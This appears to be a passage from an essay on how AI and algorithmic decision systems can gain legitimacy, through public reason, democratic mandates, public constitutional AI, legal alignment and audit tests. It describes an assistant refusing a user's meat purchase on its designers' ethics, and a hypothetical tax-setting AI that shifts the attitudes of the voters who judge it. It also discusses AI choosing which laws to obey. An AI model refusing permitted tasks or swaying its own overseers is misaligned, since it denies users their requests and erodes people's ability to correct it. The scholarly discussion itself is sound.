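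John Rawls's idea of public reason holds that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, whatever their religion or philosophy. In 2018 Reuben Binns suggested applying the idea to algorithms. But Rawls meant it for fundamentals such as free speech and equal political rights, on which reasonable people largely agree. Designers of a bail tool have to decide how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime, and reasonable people disagree about that. They also disagree about Amsterdam's choice among four ways to count wrongful suspicion. Public reasons can rule out some answers, such as ignoring the errors made about one group, but many others remain acceptable. They may rule out more for systems that shape society's basic institutions, or within a profession whose members share many assumptions.

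Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives every person equal influence over the decision. This removes the objection that some people rule over others, though they do not claim that it makes the results fairer. Millions of people cannot vote on every model, but they can elect and replace representatives who run on clear platforms, and challenge their decisions.

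Voters don't need to understand the technology either. Legislatures decide who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and they let insurers set each premium. This supports the clinic manager's reply that she can't seek a mandate for every rule. But the insurance example doesn't settle how detailed the mandate has to be, and Boston's parents rejected a timetable even though their School Committee had properly approved its aims.

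In real democracies, rich people have more influence than poor ones. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote still gives a body some. This is sensible, but it means a body with a weak mandate can't settle an argument simply by pointing out that it was elected.

### Legitimacy as public recognition

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses legitimacy in the descriptive sense, meaning that people accept power over them as rightful, and asks how law can help them see it that way. He points out that social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise but still faced a crisis over who had put them in charge.

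Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means making the important rules in institutions whose authority people already recognise, such as legislatures, regulators or professional bodies. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know and can learn, with a plain-language rulebook, a log of changes and a short statement of reasons whenever the trade-offs change. Contestation means review by an impartial person who has full access to the records and the power to put things right, with published deadlines.

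Abiri applies these principles to AI companies in a proposal called public constitutional AI. Some companies already train their models on a written list of principles. He would have public bodies adopt that list, publish the reasons for it and revise it on a schedule. The list would also have local additions, because few rules would be recognised everywhere.

Some of Abiri's own evidence shows the weakness of recognition as a standard. He cites a survey experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which merely putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came with no rights or independent courts. He presents this as a limited benefit of legal form and warns that companies can exploit it, but if legitimacy consists only of belief, the censors did gain some legitimacy.

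His account works better as advice to a body that already has a right to decide. Such a body still needs people to cooperate, and they are more likely to do so if they can find the rules and win an appeal. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows the limits of procedure alone. Abiri grants that the board can improve how Meta moderates content, but the board does not explain why Meta should have so much power over public speech.

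Public bodies can also withdraw the protections they grant. Abiri cites a 2024 White House memo that required federal agencies to consult the public and to offer people a remedy when AI contributed to a decision against them. The next administration replaced it in April 2025, though the new memo still requires human oversight of high-impact uses and a way to appeal decisions.

### Borrowing authority from the law

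A developer that can't hold elections could at least follow rules made by elected governments. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to design AI systems that obey the law, interpret their instructions as a judge might, and owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. For instance, an AI agent building a website would respect copyright as if it were a human designer, even if the law didn't apply to it directly.

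Law is attractive as a source of rules mainly because democratic legislatures debate it in public, courts test it in real disputes, and officials often have to give reasons. Companies write most of the rules for today's chatbots, with little outside scrutiny. Law also has methods for resolving conflicts between values, whereas a company may list both honesty and kindness as principles without saying which comes first.

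Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound, since the law does not cover much of what people find wrong. Ranking a feed for engagement is mostly legal, and so is a private American insurer's use of the QALY. Legal permission to pursue a goal does not give anyone the authority to impose it on others.

Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system clearly should not help enforce laws supporting slavery or genocide. But a system that picks which laws to obey is exercising discretion that no legislature gave it. They suggest using international human rights law as a guide. This handles extreme cases better than less extreme ones, such as a tax that falls unfairly on a small minority.

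Perfect obedience to the law can also cause problems. Legislators write many laws expecting that people will sometimes break them, so a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit could delay someone who urgently needs a hospital. And if AI systems help to draft the laws they follow, the authority they take from those laws comes partly from themselves.

### Fair procedures for choosing an AI's values

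Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that aligning AI with one moral outlook risks "unjust value imposition or even domination", and that its principles should instead come from a fair process. In one small trial of this approach in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. But the company still decided whom to ask, how to turn the votes into principles and whether to use them in a product, so the participants were consulted but did not authorise anything.

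Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what a democratic process could justify. They argue that proving which values were correct would justify building them in. Nobody can prove this, and the hope is that a democratic decision will provide the justification instead.

One defence of that hope is that crowds are wise. If 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and judge independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of experts. It also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which people dispute.

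The other defence is that imposing values on people coerces them. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes its designers' ethics on its user. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the user is not coerced if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. Breaking up monopolies might therefore protect her freedom as much as a vote would. Competition helps with shopping assistants, but not with a benefits office or a liver transplant waiting list, where no competitor exists.

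They also ask what justifies the procedure itself. A fair vote assumes that everyone's voice should count equally, and someone might reject that. If the process accepts only principles that everybody supports, it may produce too few to guide a machine. Experts would then have to add more, which brings back the original complaint.

Steingrüber and Baum regard neither objection as decisive, and favour combining expert judgement with public participation. The objection about procedure is probably weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to letting experts decide. People who disagree have to use some procedure, and one that treats them as equals and lets them revise the outcome is easier to justify than one that doesn't.

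### The case for writing the goal down

Institutions can be slow, unjust or influenced by the industries they regulate. For example, the kidney redesign took about ten years, and the Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI. People who want to write goals as formulas can fairly reply that a formula at least lets everyone see what an institution is doing.

*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which a country that broadly agrees on reducing economic inequality lets an AI system run its tax policy. Officials choose the measure of inequality, which taxes and exemptions the system may change, and which data it can access. The system then tries different taxes on real people and keeps adjusting them based on how people react.

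They assume that the system works, but still find three problems with it. It pursues equality at the expense of other values, such as freedom. It treats people as sources of revenue, which weakens their sense that they owe it to one another to pay tax. It also shapes what people want as it learns how they respond.

The most serious obstacle to building legitimacy into the objective is that the system can influence the people who judge it. Suppose a country votes every five years on whether to keep the system. If the system has spent those years changing voters' attitudes to tax, their approval is partly a result of its influence. Ordinary governments influence opinion too, but they face an opposition that tries to change it back.

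Mökander and Schroeder nevertheless see a benefit in making officials write the goal down. Few people understand tax law, but most can join an argument about whether to aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities. Officials now soften the effects of laws by applying them unevenly, so thorough enforcement could also reveal that people don't much like those laws.

The AI Economist's score partly supports this argument. Anyone can work out from the published formula that the score ignores the richest worker's income. The same judgement would be harder to detect in a finance minister who simply felt that the rich had enough. But most readers wouldn't see it in the words "equality times productivity", so public debate needs the consequences as well as the formula. A table of who gains and who loses would probably help more than the algebra.

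### Tests for notice, reasons and appeal

A middle position uses formal tests for some of the conditions that legitimate power has to meet, and lets institutions keep the right to set the goal. A system that fails a test is open to objection no matter who authorised it, but passing removes only that objection.

For public decisions about individuals, three conditions are fairly easy to test.

| Condition | A possible test | What a system can pass and still get wrong |
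|---|---|---|
| Notice | Auditors check whether people heard about the decision in time to act | The letter may be impossible to understand |
| Reasons | Auditors change the fact given as the reason, run the system again and see whether the decision changes | The reason may be true but unacceptable |
| Appeal | Auditors plant wrongful refusals and count how many the reviewers correct | The reviewers may be applying an unjust rule correctly |

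Suppose a welfare office writes to an applicant that it refused her because she has €9,000 in savings. If the system still refuses her when an auditor sets the savings to zero, the letter did not give the full reason. An auditor can test the appeals process in a similar way, by planting wrong decisions among the cases that reviewers see. The share of appeals that succeed is not enough to judge the process, because a low share could mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers uphold every decision. If reviewers correct only 2 of 20 planted errors, the process does not provide a real review.

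These tests would have caught some of the failures in earlier cases. Britain's liver score would have failed the tests for notice and appeal, because Sarah Meredith learned of it by accident and could not challenge it. SyRI would have failed the test for reasons.

However, deciding what the tests require also involves values. A surgeon can't delay a liver transplant while the patient ranked second appeals, so patients would need a way to challenge the scoring rule before any particular offer. Longer notice and better reviews also cost money that an agency could spend on benefits. And agencies will learn to satisfy the tests, as hospitals did with waiting times, so auditors would need to vary the tests without warning.

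A parliament could choose a few welfare formulas that its members would defend and have the AI Economist work out the best taxes for each. It would then publish who gains and loses under each version, vote on one, and give the law an expiry date. If taxes had to change faster than parliament could vote, the law could set limits within which the program might adjust them, much as legislatures set limits for insurers. The members could still choose badly, as the Dutch parliament did with SyRI, which is a reason to let courts review the law and to make it easy for the next parliament to repeal.
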